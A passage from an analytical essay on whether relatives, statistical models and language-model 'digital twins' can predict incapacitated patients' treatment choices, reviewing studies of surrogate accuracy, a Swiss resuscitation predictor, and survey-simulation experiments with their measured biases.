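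Other studies are more encouraging. Clayton and colleagues report that in Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. At those odds, a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 74% of the time. However, families who have such conversations may differ in other ways from families who don't, and only random assignment can remove that problem. Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 couples found that discussion made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know but no less likely to be wrong, so they may have been right somewhat more often.

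The effect is weak partly because patients and surrogates disagree about whether they have talked at all. In 2017, Fried and colleagues asked 350 patients and their surrogates whether they had taken various steps to plan ahead, such as discussing life-sustaining treatment. On average, the two gave matching answers only 75% of the time. Yale Daily News' *surrogates overly confident of patients treatment preferences* (2018) gives the example of someone who sees a person in a persistent vegetative state on television, remarks "I would never want to be like that" and counts this as a conversation, while the other person may not have noticed. If S once said something similar, her husband and her parents could honestly disagree about whether she had ever expressed a view. Even if they all remembered the remark, they could not tell from it whether she meant to refuse a feeding tube after six months.

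More specific methods may work better. In a small trial, Volandes showed some patient-surrogate pairs a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others only a verbal description. All the surrogates who saw the video predicted the patient's choice correctly, compared with 33% of the rest. But only eight pairs saw it, and there were only three options. The video may also have led patients and surrogates to the same choice, which would raise agreement without teaching the surrogates anything about the patients. In a 2022 nursing-home study by Towsley, residents stated their wishes on video. Relatives and staff given the intervention scored 58% in one group and 66% in another, against 43% in the control group. The study had only 36 residents, so it is promising but weak evidence that a clear record helps more than a general talk.

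### Families deciding together

Relatives could also pool their knowledge of the patient. Frey and colleagues recruited 253 people from 64 families and randomly chose one member of each family to act as the patient. The patients stated their choices in 24 scenarios, which combined eight states of health with three life-threatening complications. Their relatives first predicted these choices individually, then discussed each scenario until they agreed on a prediction.

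The surrogate the patient had chosen was right 68% of the time, the one Swiss law would appoint 70%, and a relative picked at random 67%. Family discussion was right 71% of the time, and a majority vote of the individual predictions 72%. The differences are too small to favour any of these methods on accuracy.

Combining opinions usually helps because different people's mistakes cancel out, but relatives may all be wrong about the patient in the same way. A group can also do worse than its best-informed member. Suppose only S's husband heard her talk about her grandmother's last months, and both her parents disagree with him about what she would choose. In a vote, they would outvote him, and the most useful evidence would be lost. A discussion could let the family use that evidence if he mentioned it and her parents believed him.

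The vote's accuracy also depended on how the researchers broke ties, which occurred in 17% of cases. It was about 71% when they counted a tie as a refusal and 64% when they counted it as a wish for treatment, because relatives already predicted treatment too often. In the most divisive scenarios, however, only the discussions and the votes clearly distinguished patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. This is the best evidence for involving the whole family, but it comes from only eight scenarios.

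### Are surrogates no better than chance?

Relatives generally predict a patient's choices better than chance. Surrogates in the 2006 review were right 68% of the time, against 50% for random guessing on a yes/no question. In the study by Frey and colleagues, even a randomly picked relative's accuracy had a confidence interval of 64% to 70%. Pruchno and colleagues concluded in 2008 that relatives could not predict preferences about life-sustaining care better than chance, and others have repeated the claim, but it is wrong as a general statement.

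The claim is closer to the truth in hard cases. Where opinion was divided, relatives in that study were right only about 60% of the time, and the signal detection analysis could not clearly distinguish individual surrogates' performance from guessing. Surrogates can also do better than chance without doing better than the modal baseline, as the Swiss question about life-prolonging treatment shows. Relatives clearly know something about what patients want, but it is much less clear how much of that knowledge is specific to the particular patient.

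### Kim's case for surrogates

The bioethicist Scott Kim argued in 2014 that surrogates may be more accurate than people assume. He noted that when researchers ask people again about future medical decisions, only 60% to 80% of their preferences stay the same, so an average surrogate matches a patient's choices about as well as the patient's own earlier answers do. A sizable minority of patients may also have no preference to predict.

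Both points have merit. Suppose 20% of patients have no real preference and answer a yes/no question arbitrarily. Surrogates will match half of those answers by chance, so an overall score of 68% means they are right about 72.5% of the time for everyone else. But surrogates can score higher than the retest agreement rate. One who always knew patients' settled answers could score about 72% at the bottom of Kim's range and 89% at the top, so 68% is close to the best possible score at the bottom of the range but well short of it at the top. Both points also apply to statistical models, so they are reasons to expect less from any predictor and don't favour relatives over models.

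The test conditions may also put relatives at a disadvantage. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the usual studies to the "Newlywed Game", a television quiz about how well couples know each other, and argues that such studies overlook how surrogates make decisions in practice. In a real case, a relative can question the doctors, watch how the patient responds to treatment and ask other family members what the patient has said in the past. This could make real predictions better than those in the studies, though grief and exhaustion could make them worse.

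Kim's remaining argument is that many people exercise their autonomy by trusting relatives to use the relatives' own judgment. If so, wrong predictions would matter less, though they would be just as common. In *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) asked 503 Americans aged 50 or over whether they would want to join various dementia studies if they lost capacity, and whether a close relative could overrule that choice. Depending on the study described, 57% to 71% would let a relative overrule them, though most would give only "some" leeway. Among those who did not want to take part, 36% to 43% would still let a relative enrol them.

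## How accurate are the medical predictions built so far?

Relatives are right about two thirds of the time, so a model need not be very accurate to compete with them. One of the first models that researchers tested against relatives was just the modal baseline, which predicts that every patient will give the answer most patients give.

### Predicting the majority's choice

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, compared the majority rule with the predictions of surrogates chosen by 401 American outpatients aged 65 or over. The patients said whether they would want each of four treatments, including resuscitation and tube feeding, in nine situations ranging from their current health to a coma with no chance of recovery. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers no more accurately than the majority rule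 did.

It doesn't follow that the surrogates knew nothing about their own patient in particular. Suppose a share *m* of patients, more than half, would refuse some treatment. The majority rule predicts refusal for everyone and is right for exactly that share. A surrogate who simply gives their own answer, and whose views have no connection with the patient's, will agree with the patient only this often:

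*m*² + (1 − *m*)²

If 75% of people would refuse, that comes to 62.5%. A surrogate therefore has to know a fair amount about the patient just to be as accurate as a rule that uses no information about any individual. The rule is wrong about every patient in the minority, whereas surrogates judge some of those patients correctly but misjudge some of the majority.

This suggests combining the two. Suppose a surrogate is right with probability *a*, whatever the patient would choose. When the surrogate contradicts the majority, they are more likely to be right only if *a* is greater than *m*. At the average accuracy of 68%, a surrogate's prediction should outweigh a majority of 60% but not one of 75%. Since surrogates tend to predict treatment too often, one who predicts a refusal probably deserves more weight than this, and one who predicts acceptance probably deserves less.

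Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, questioned patients and surrogates three times over two years, using the same four treatments and nine situations. Their model included only choices with a large enough majority, and 27 of the 36 qualified at the start. Two years later, four of those no longer qualified and five others did, and every change in the majority's view was towards refusing treatment. Both the original model and an updated one predicted patients' answers better than surrogates did at the time. Adding facts such as age, gender and whether the patient had made plans for future care did not change that result.

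The nine choices left out of the original model matter because a majority rule helps little where there is no clear majority, and relatives' predictions are also least accurate in those cases. The rule is most useful when a family is about to insist on something that hardly anyone wants.

A majority rule also works only if somebody has already asked people the relevant question. The rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested in 2007 avoids this by predicting from the patient's chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Because the rule gives the same answer for everybody in a given scenario, they could test it without recruiting patients. If 80% of the patients in an old study refused a ventilator and the rule predicted refusal, it was right for 80% of them. They calculated the rule's accuracy this way for scenarios from existing surrogate studies and compared it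 with the surrogates' accuracy. But they had to drop any scenario that didn't describe the patient's likely condition after treatment, or that ended in a condition for which there were no public opinion data. The rule was as accurate as the surrogates on the remaining scenarios, which are the ones it was designed for.

### A Swiss model of who wants resuscitation

Researchers took a long time to build anything closer to Rid and Wendler's plan. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) presents the first proof of concept for a patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. Starke and colleagues used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict only whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

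The researchers trained three models to suit different amounts of information a doctor might have. The simplest used demographic facts such as age, sex and number of children. A clinical model added what a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, such as illnesses, smoking and vaccinations. A personalized model also had the person's answers about values and temperament, for example how much it matters to them not to be a burden or not to die alone, how often they pray and how lonely they are. The researchers split the participants into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group.

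The best accuracy was 70.6%. With 1,811 people, sampling error alone could move that figure by about two percentage points in either direction. All three models predicted better than the participants' partners, who answered for about 800 of the participants. In the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an AI researcher and an emergency doctor discuss the study and recall accuracies of about 58% for the partners, above 60% for the demographic model and above 70% for the personalized one.

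Whether 70.6% accuracy is good depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. In *I Wish I Knew*, the study of Swiss couples, 63.3% did. If the share was similar here, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model would then have been about seven points more accurate than that, and the demographic model might have been barely more accurate.

The partners' score needs a similar correction. Partners could answer "I don't know", but the models could not, and neither can a partner in an emergency department. Suppose a tenth of the partners gave this answer and the others were right 65% of the time, roughly the rate in the couples study on questions that divided people. Counting every "I don't know" as a mistake gives 58.5%, very close to the figure from the podcast. If the undecided partners had all guessed "yes", the score would have been about 65%.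 These inputs come from other sources, so the calculation only illustrates how a change in scoring could halve a lead of 12 or 13 points over partners.

By the podcast's figures, the personal information added several points, which would be the study's most interesting result, since the whole case for a P4 depends on it. The hosts also report that demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions most, ahead of medical history and values. Both can be true because a measure of influence ranks each input separately, so age may come first even if a couple of dozen questions about values each contribute a little. The inputs also overlap. If older people worry more about being a burden, a model can pick up part of that worry from age alone, which makes the question about values look less important than it is.

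Accuracy also doesn't show which way a model errs, which matters a great deal for resuscitation. The usual practice in an emergency is to resuscitate unless there is an instruction not to. Among 100 people like those in the couples study, this would resuscitate about 37 who did not want it and deny it to nobody who did. A model with 70.6% accuracy would make about 29 mistakes, but some of them would deny resuscitation to people who wanted it. If that mistake is twice as bad as an unwanted resuscitation, the model does less harm than the usual practice only when it makes fewer than about seven such mistakes. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is below one. A low ratio may be fairer, because resuscitation often fails and withholding it therefore takes away only a chance of survival. Even so, overall accuracy does not justify using such a model to withhold resuscitation.

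Earp and colleagues call the Swiss model a preliminary "P4-like prototype" and find it encouraging. They note the irony that Starke and Ralf Jox built it after calling hopes for a P4 overly optimistic. But those earlier doubts were about language models, whose answers can be inconsistent and can change when a question is reworded. The Swiss model learned from people's answers to fixed survey questions and does not use personal writings such as emails. It is a PPP with unusually personal inputs, and its success is weak evidence about whether a language model could make similar predictions from someone's writings.

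It also depends on the patient having answered the personal questions in advance. For S, the doctors could fill in the demographic model and most of the clinical one, but her answers about being a burden would have to come from her husband or her parents.

### Language models and invented patients

The first tests of language models used fictional patients, which avoided the need to find real ones. In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions* (2024), Nolan and colleagues wrote scenarios about 50 incapacitated patients and gave each patient several sets of values. A language model recommended for or against treatment, and experts rated how reasonable the recommendation was and how well it reflected the stated values. This tested whether the model could read a description of a patient's values and work out what follows from them.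 The descriptions could not be incomplete or mistaken, as a relative's account of a real patient can be, because the fictional patients had no values other than the ones written for them.

Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), used a discrete choice experiment, a standard tool of health economics. In such an experiment, a respondent chooses repeatedly between treatments that differ in features such as how long they prolong life and how unpleasant they are, and a statistician infers from the choices how much weight the respondent gives each feature. Cheng used a computer to generate the choices of synthetic patients. Cheng then gave GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, a sample of a synthetic patient's choices and had it predict others.

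GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%) and 69.9% in another, where the results varied more because the sample questions were randomized. In a third experiment, which changed the number of sample questions, accuracy was 53% with five and 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a fourth, GPT-4 did better on questions where the treatments differed more obviously.

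The usual mathematics of these experiments predicts that last result. Each treatment has a value *V* for the patient, which is the sum of its features multiplied by the patient's weights, and the probability that the patient chooses treatment A over treatment B is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*_A − *V*_B))

Suppose a patient gives a weight of 0.2 to each extra month of life and −0.5 to each week in hospital. Treatment A offers ten extra months and two weeks in hospital, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Treatment B offers four extra months at home, worth 0.8. The difference is 0.2, so the patient chooses A about 55% of the time, and even a predictor that knew the weights exactly would be right only 55% of the time. If A offered 16 months instead, the difference would be 1.4 and the best possible accuracy would be about 80%. A score of 70% can therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on how close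 the choices were.

Cheng concludes that GPT-4 was about as accurate as surrogate decision makers. The accuracy figures are close, but GPT-4 was predicting synthetic patients, while surrogates in the usual studies predict real people. A synthetic patient follows the same rule on every question, apart from any randomness the programmer adds, and the question includes every feature that affects the choice. Real people may be swayed by something that isn't in the questionnaire, like a memory of a parent's death. The experiments do show that a language model can partly learn a consistent pattern of trade-offs from ten examples, which is few enough for a clinic visit.

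### Learning from a real person's choices

Real people are harder to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions, separately for each person, was right 82% of the time when people had to choose and 76% when they could also express indecision. The 20 decisions therefore contained enough information to predict the person's other decisions, but the language models didn't use it. Allocating a kidney to a stranger is a moral judgment rather than a choice about one's own treatment, but any test of a P4 should also compare the language model with a simple model fitted to the patient's answers, because if the simple model does as well, the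 language model adds only its ability to converse.

The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a language model that uses structured medical scenarios to learn how a person's priorities, such as comfort, independence and length of life, change from one situation to another. In a new scenario, it suggests a choice and shows which values led to the suggestion. An early prototype's suggestions matched its participants' choices 86.7% of the time.

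Agreement of this kind can mean either that the system predicted an answer the participant had already given or that the participant saw a suggestion and accepted it. Only the first tests prediction, because people facing a hard question may well accept a reasoned suggestion they would never have reached alone. The developers intend the system to help people deliberate, and acceptance may be what matters for that purpose, but an incapacitated patient cannot accept or correct a suggestion.

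Even a genuine test of prediction gives only a rough estimate of accuracy if it is small. Suppose a model learns from ten patients' decisions about medical dilemmas, then predicts five further choices by each patient and gets 40 of the 50 right. If the choices were independent, its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 67% and 89%. But one patient's five choices are not independent. The model can easily get all five right for a patient who refuses everything, and may get all five wrong for a patient with unusual views. In the extreme case where each patient's five predictions were all right or all wrong, the study would in effect contain ten observations, and the range would be about 49% to 94%.

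A high score could also come from test questions that closely resemble the training questions. Someone who has declined a ventilator in three dilemmas will probably decline one in a fourth. Researchers could measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from this similarity by testing a rule that copies the patient's answer to the most similar earlier dilemma.

Comparing the model with surrogates would need similar care, because the model would have the patient's own decisions on closely related questions, while the surrogates would have to rely on memory. A fairer comparison would let some surrogates read those decisions without seeing the model's prediction.

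Every predictor that uses a language model faces a further difficulty. The philosopher Nate Sharadin objects that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness or choice of words, often substantially affect the model's output, so it is unclear which output should count as the prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test prompts systematically and combine the answers to several versions, and that framing affects human judgment as well. Combining answers removes random variation, but it can't remove a bias that all the versions share, for instance towards whatever view was most common in the model's original training text. This bias would go unnoticed in a patient with conventional wishes, and might even raise the accuracy score.

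### From test subjects to incapacitated patients

Ferrario and colleagues (2025) observe in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that, eighteen years after the first proposal, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor for routine use. All the evidence therefore comes from simulations or from people who could still answer for themselves. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm the predictions in the cases that matter, where patients cannot answer, and add that even patients who recover may no longer want what they wanted before. Relatives' predictions have the same problems, and Earp and colleagues recommend comparing the available methods with each other instead of with an ideal.

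That is sensible if the methods rank the same in the hospital as they did in the test, and there is some reason to expect they will. If hypothetical answers match real choices 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, a model that scored 70.6% in the test would be right about real choices 62% of the time, and partners who scored 58% would be right 55% of the time. The gap narrows, but the order stays the same. The order could change if relatives learn something at the bedside that no questionnaire captures, or if grief makes their predictions less accurate than they were in the study. Existing tests of predictors can't rule out either possibility.

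Another question is what these models predict. Developers who considered building a resuscitation predictor got stuck on this almost immediately, according to their BMJ blog post. They could train a program on the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted there, what the patient and doctor would probably have agreed after a proper discussion, or whether doctors would in fact attempt resuscitation. Hospital records contain the first and last of these, but substituted judgment requires something closer to the other two.

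The difference is large for resuscitation, because people often misjudge how many patients survive it. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues studied 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over, drawn from the same European survey that supplied the data for the Swiss model. They warn that because of false beliefs about survival, people's stated choices may not match what they really want. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, found that patients were 1.37 times as likely to choose against resuscitation when doctors discussed the likely outcomes with them. If that ratio held for the Swiss couples, the share refusing would rise from about 37% to about 50%, and there would no longer be a majority in favour. A model trained on the uninformed answers could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about many informed ones. Developers have to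 decide before they collect any data whether a proxy should reproduce a patient's mistaken belief about survival, which is partly an ethical question.

The existing evidence doesn't cover a patient like S, a woman of 26 who has spent six months without awareness and whose family must decide about a feeding tube. Every patient in the majority-choice studies was at least 65, and the Swiss model was trained on a survey of older adults about a sudden emergency. A predictor built in the same way could cover S's situation if enough young people answered questions about it, though few of them would have thought about it before.

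Earp and colleagues suggest a stronger test. Researchers would look for people who are close to losing capacity, predict their choices from earlier data alone, and compare the predictions with what these people say shortly before the loss and, where possible, after recovery. Patients awaiting major surgery with a high risk of delirium would be suitable. Answers given shortly before the loss are more valuable than those given after recovery, because they come from a person who is ill and knows what is at stake.

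Answers given after recovery are harder to use. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (2025) reports on a hospital project whose predictions researchers can check only if the patients survive. Most patients whose doctors respected their refusal of treatment will have died, so researchers will mainly be asking people who received treatment. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a research review, adds that survivors judge with hindsight and that only a minority regret their treatment. A model that always predicted "treat" would appear very accurate in such a study. To correct for this, researchers would need a record of what the patients who died had wanted, but doctors would not have needed a prediction for patients with such a record.

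## How well do language models predict a person from interviews and surveys?

The medical tests of language models have mostly used invented patients or small groups of volunteers. Social scientists have run much larger tests, in which a model predicts how a person answered a survey. Few of the survey questions concern medical treatment, but the tests show how much each kind of record affects the model's accuracy.

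Two of these studies seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a long interview and a set of survey answers greatly improved a model's predictions, but Peng and colleagues found that adding 500 earlier answers to 14 demographic facts made predictions hardly any more accurate.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In the summer of 2024, each of the 1,052 participants in Park and colleagues' study talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It read out 99 questions adapted from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States, and added about 82 follow-up questions of its own. The interview began with the participant's life story and moved on to work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then completed the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and attitudes,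 as well as a 44-item personality questionnaire and five games played for money.

The researchers prompted Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, with one kind of a person's records at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. They always left out the answers it had to predict.

| Record given to the model | Survey answers matched | Personality correlation | Average error in money games (0 to 1) |
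|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Models given a participant's interview or a set of their survey answers scored about nine points higher on survey predictions than models given demographic facts, and models given both scored about three points higher still. Models given a self-description, a paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they might to a stranger, did no better than models given demographic facts.

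The personality correlations look high partly because the researchers calculated them within each person, across five traits, so a model can do well by knowing how people in general score. The demographic simulation had a correlation of 0.73, but its average error on a five-point scale was 0.65, the same as giving everyone the sample's average scores. Using both the interview and the survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, which is about halfway to the 0.30 found when participants answered again.

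The best survey predictions came from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning it on other participants' records and answers, including their answers to the questions it was later tested on, raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. When it was fine-tuned on demographic facts and answers alone, it reached only 62.2%, so having a detailed record of the person added 13 points.

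A conventional statistical model did almost as well. It learned from about 840 other participants' answers to each question and predicted a new person's answer from that person's demographic facts and other survey answers. It matched 72.6% of answers, and 69.8% when it learned from only 200 people. This is in effect a PPP with a very long questionnaire. A hospital that can put its exact question to a few hundred people may therefore not need a language model. But a language model can predict answers to a question nobody has asked before, and it can use an interview. When the researchers converted the interview transcripts into numbers for the statistical model, it matched only 61.6%.

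The 2024 version of the study reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for interview simulations run on GPT-4o, an older model. The revised version leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Without them, GPT-4o's normalized accuracy is 83%, and its exact-match accuracy is 65.6%. Keeping those questions would have raised Opus 5.5's score from interviews by 2.9 points.

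### What a model can find in an interview

Park and colleagues had Claude read 200 of the transcripts and check each one for answers to the 150 survey questions. Claude found that, on average, participants had stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and had stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. Some implied answers were almost certain, such as that a participant who had been on disability for 17 years was unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Others were less certain, such as a view on the death penalty inferred from a participant's description of herself as very liberal.

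The interviews stated or implied the answer to about 70% of the questions about facts, behaviour and the participants' descriptions of themselves, but to only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. A proxy mainly has to predict judgments, which are closer to attitudes. But even when the transcript neither stated nor implied an answer, the interview simulations were about five points more accurate than the demographic ones. The researchers don't fully know why. Perhaps many small clues, none enough to settle an answer, together give a useful picture of the person.

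Survey answers were more useful than interviews for predicting attitudes, while interviews were more useful for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being. Surveys did well partly because they included questions closely related to the ones being predicted. For instance, when the model had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, its prompt could include the same person's view of sex between teenagers. This doesn't make the prediction invalid, but it shows that a record is more useful when it covers similar questions. Similarly, someone's answer about a ventilator would probably help a model predict their answer about a feeding tube.

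The two-hour interview could have been shorter. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it. Fine-tuning a P4 on a person's writings might therefore make it imitate their style convincingly without making its predictions much more accurate.

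A random fifth of a long interview still covers many subjects, so a 25-minute interview about only childhood and work might lead to less accurate predictions.

### Choices with money at stake

A detailed record did not help predict people's choices in the money games. No prompted simulation was more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone, which had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.39 for random guessing.

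Across the five games, the simulations' choices were closer to the ones that would earn the most money than the participants' choices were, and adding interviews and survey answers did not reduce this difference. In one of the games, four players each receive $4 and can put any of it into a shared pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Each dollar a player puts in returns only 50 cents to that player, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing, but real people often contribute.

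Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but fine-tuning on demographic facts alone reduced it almost as much, to 0.25. Both fine-tuned models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. They had learned how people in general play these games, and their predictions now overestimated generosity instead of selfishness.

It is hard to say how much this should worry the designers of a medical proxy, because the games offered a bonus of at most $10 and the interviews hardly touched on anything like them. If self-descriptions are the problem, it might help to add observed behaviour to the record, as Park and colleagues suggest, such as a log of someone's everyday computer use. The closest medical equivalent would be the treatment decisions a patient has already made.

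### Testing twins on new questions

Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking about two and a half hours in total. More than half the questions were about personality, and the rest covered reasoning ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biased thinking, prices people would pay, and demographic facts. In an earlier test by the dataset's creators, digital twins built from these answers were 72% accurate, which was 88% as high as the participants' consistency with their own answers. But that test did not compare the twins with a model given only demographic facts, and many of its questions came from famous experiments that may have been in the model's training text.

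Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, all preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a news article, apply for a job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. At least one study was completed by 1,784 people, and the researchers put the same questions to these people's twins, which ran on GPT-4.1.

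On average, the twins scored 0.748, almost the same as when they were given only demographic facts. Their correlation across people was 0.20. They did better on questions about technology, thinking skills and social life than on politics. They did worse on questions where one answer was clearly more respectable, because they tended to choose that answer.

To find out whether the model or the record was limiting accuracy, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question. Even when trained on 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with participants' actual answers. The twins had matched a statistical model trained on about 180 people, without seeing anybody's answer to the question. So the language model was using a good part of the information in the record, but the 500 answers were of little help in predicting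 answers to many of the new questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results differ partly because the studies measured accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on survey questions, while Peng and colleagues mostly gave credit for near misses, which gives good and bad predictions similar scores. Correlations across people are a fairer comparison. Park and colleagues' interview simulations had correlations of 0.56 for personality traits and 0.57 for survey questions with ordered answers. The second figure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, so it is somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation would be. Both are far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20.

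Unreliable answers could explain some of the remaining difference. If people's answers to the new questions had a retest correlation of only 0.5, correcting for that would raise the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.28, which is still only half as high.

The type of input doesn't explain much either, because survey answers and interviews produced almost the same accuracy on the General Social Survey. The choice of model doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the highest correlation in any arrangement was 0.23. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of the best simulations from 68.3% to 72.8%, but it also raised the accuracy of the demographic simulations from 56.2% to 60.4%. A detailed record added about 12 points with either model, so the newer model was better at predicting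 people in general but hardly better at using information about a particular person. Peng and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, which might still do better than the older models on their questions.

The most likely explanation is how closely the questions match the record. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, which the interviews also covered, and the survey simulations had answers from the same questionnaire. Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict opinions about hidden fees or online advertising from personality scores and reasoning tests. When Park and colleagues' simulations predicted behavior in the money games, which were similarly distant from the record, their correlation across people fell to about 0.11, lower than the average for Peng and colleagues' twins.

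Familiarity may also have helped, because the models' training text probably included the General Social Survey and many discussions of it. Peng and colleagues found direct evidence of such an effect. People tend to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them. The digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one testing the same tendency, so it seems they were repeating a published finding. A P4 will often have to predict choices in similarly unfamiliar situations, since a patient's exact combination of illness, prognosis and family circumstances is unlikely to appear in any textbook.

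### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins misrepresented people: too little individuality, stereotyping, uneven accuracy across social groups, an ideological lean and too much rationality. Park and colleagues later checked their own simulations for similar problems using eight statistical measures. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt reduced the distortion found with demographic facts alone by 46% to 64% on seven of the measures, but did not eliminate it on any of them.

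#### Too little individuality

The twins' answers varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). This comparison is slightly biased against the twins, since people's answers contain random variation that no model could match. Even so, in a similar comparison, Park and colleagues' best simulations agreed with the real person more often (73% of the time) than with the model's generic answers (64%). The demographic simulations agreed with the person less often (61%) than with the generic answers (75%).

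Low variation is a serious fault in a simulated population but not necessarily in a proxy. If predictions correlate at 0.2 with people's answers, their squared error is smallest when they vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. A forecaster who knows little about each person should therefore stay close to the average. By this standard, Park and colleagues' best simulations varied too much, because their answers to ordered questions had 87% of the spread of participants' answers but a correlation of only 0.64 with them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* supports this point with an experiment in which adjusting the twins' answers to match the distribution of people's answers consistently made the twins worse at telling individuals apart.

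#### Stereotyping

The full twins in Peng and colleagues' study gave answers even closer to those of twins with only demographic facts (a distance of 0.132). In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on a short self-description also tended strongly to match the demographic prediction, while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed slightly more often with the person.

A milder form of stereotyping remained. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 in the best simulations. A proxy with this fault would tend to give a conservative patient conservative views even on subjects where that patient disagreed with other conservatives.

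#### Ideological lean

Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that showed more trust in other people than the participants' own answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers, with or without a detailed record, but they did not test for a bias in favour of technology, which a politically balanced model can still have. That bias would be a particular problem for a P4 that had to predict whether S would have wanted a machine consulted about her care.

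#### Excess rationality

The twins reasoned better than the participants did, and they tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when the participants did not. Interviews and survey answers reduced every distortion that Park and colleagues measured except the excess rationality in the money games.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* found the same problem in a medical question when it tested several newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data, which include a scenario about vaccination. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the refusal rate among twins run on five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. If these twins served as proxies, they would consent for almost everyone. Substituted judgment requires a proxy to make the choice the patient would make, even if it is unwise. The refusals may well be mistakes, since psychologists use this scenario to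 show that people judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act.

Simulations can also react too strongly to details in a scenario. In one experiment repeated by Park and colleagues, participants read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications, either by accident or on purpose. People were more interested in assigning blame when the switch was deliberate, and this effect was about twice as large in the best simulations. Across five such experiments, the best simulations typically exaggerated the effect almost fivefold, and the demographic simulations more than eightfold. A small change in how a doctor describes a prognosis could therefore change a P4's answer more than it would have changed the patient's.

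#### Uneven accuracy across groups

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues measured the gap between the groups they predicted best and worst:

| Grouping | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
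|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

A detailed record reduced all three gaps to roughly the size of the gaps in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. Some of the unfairness in demographic simulations may therefore come from relying on stereotypes that fit some groups better than others. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. When the model received only an interview, the gap by race doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 points, about the same as the racial gap in participants' own consistency.

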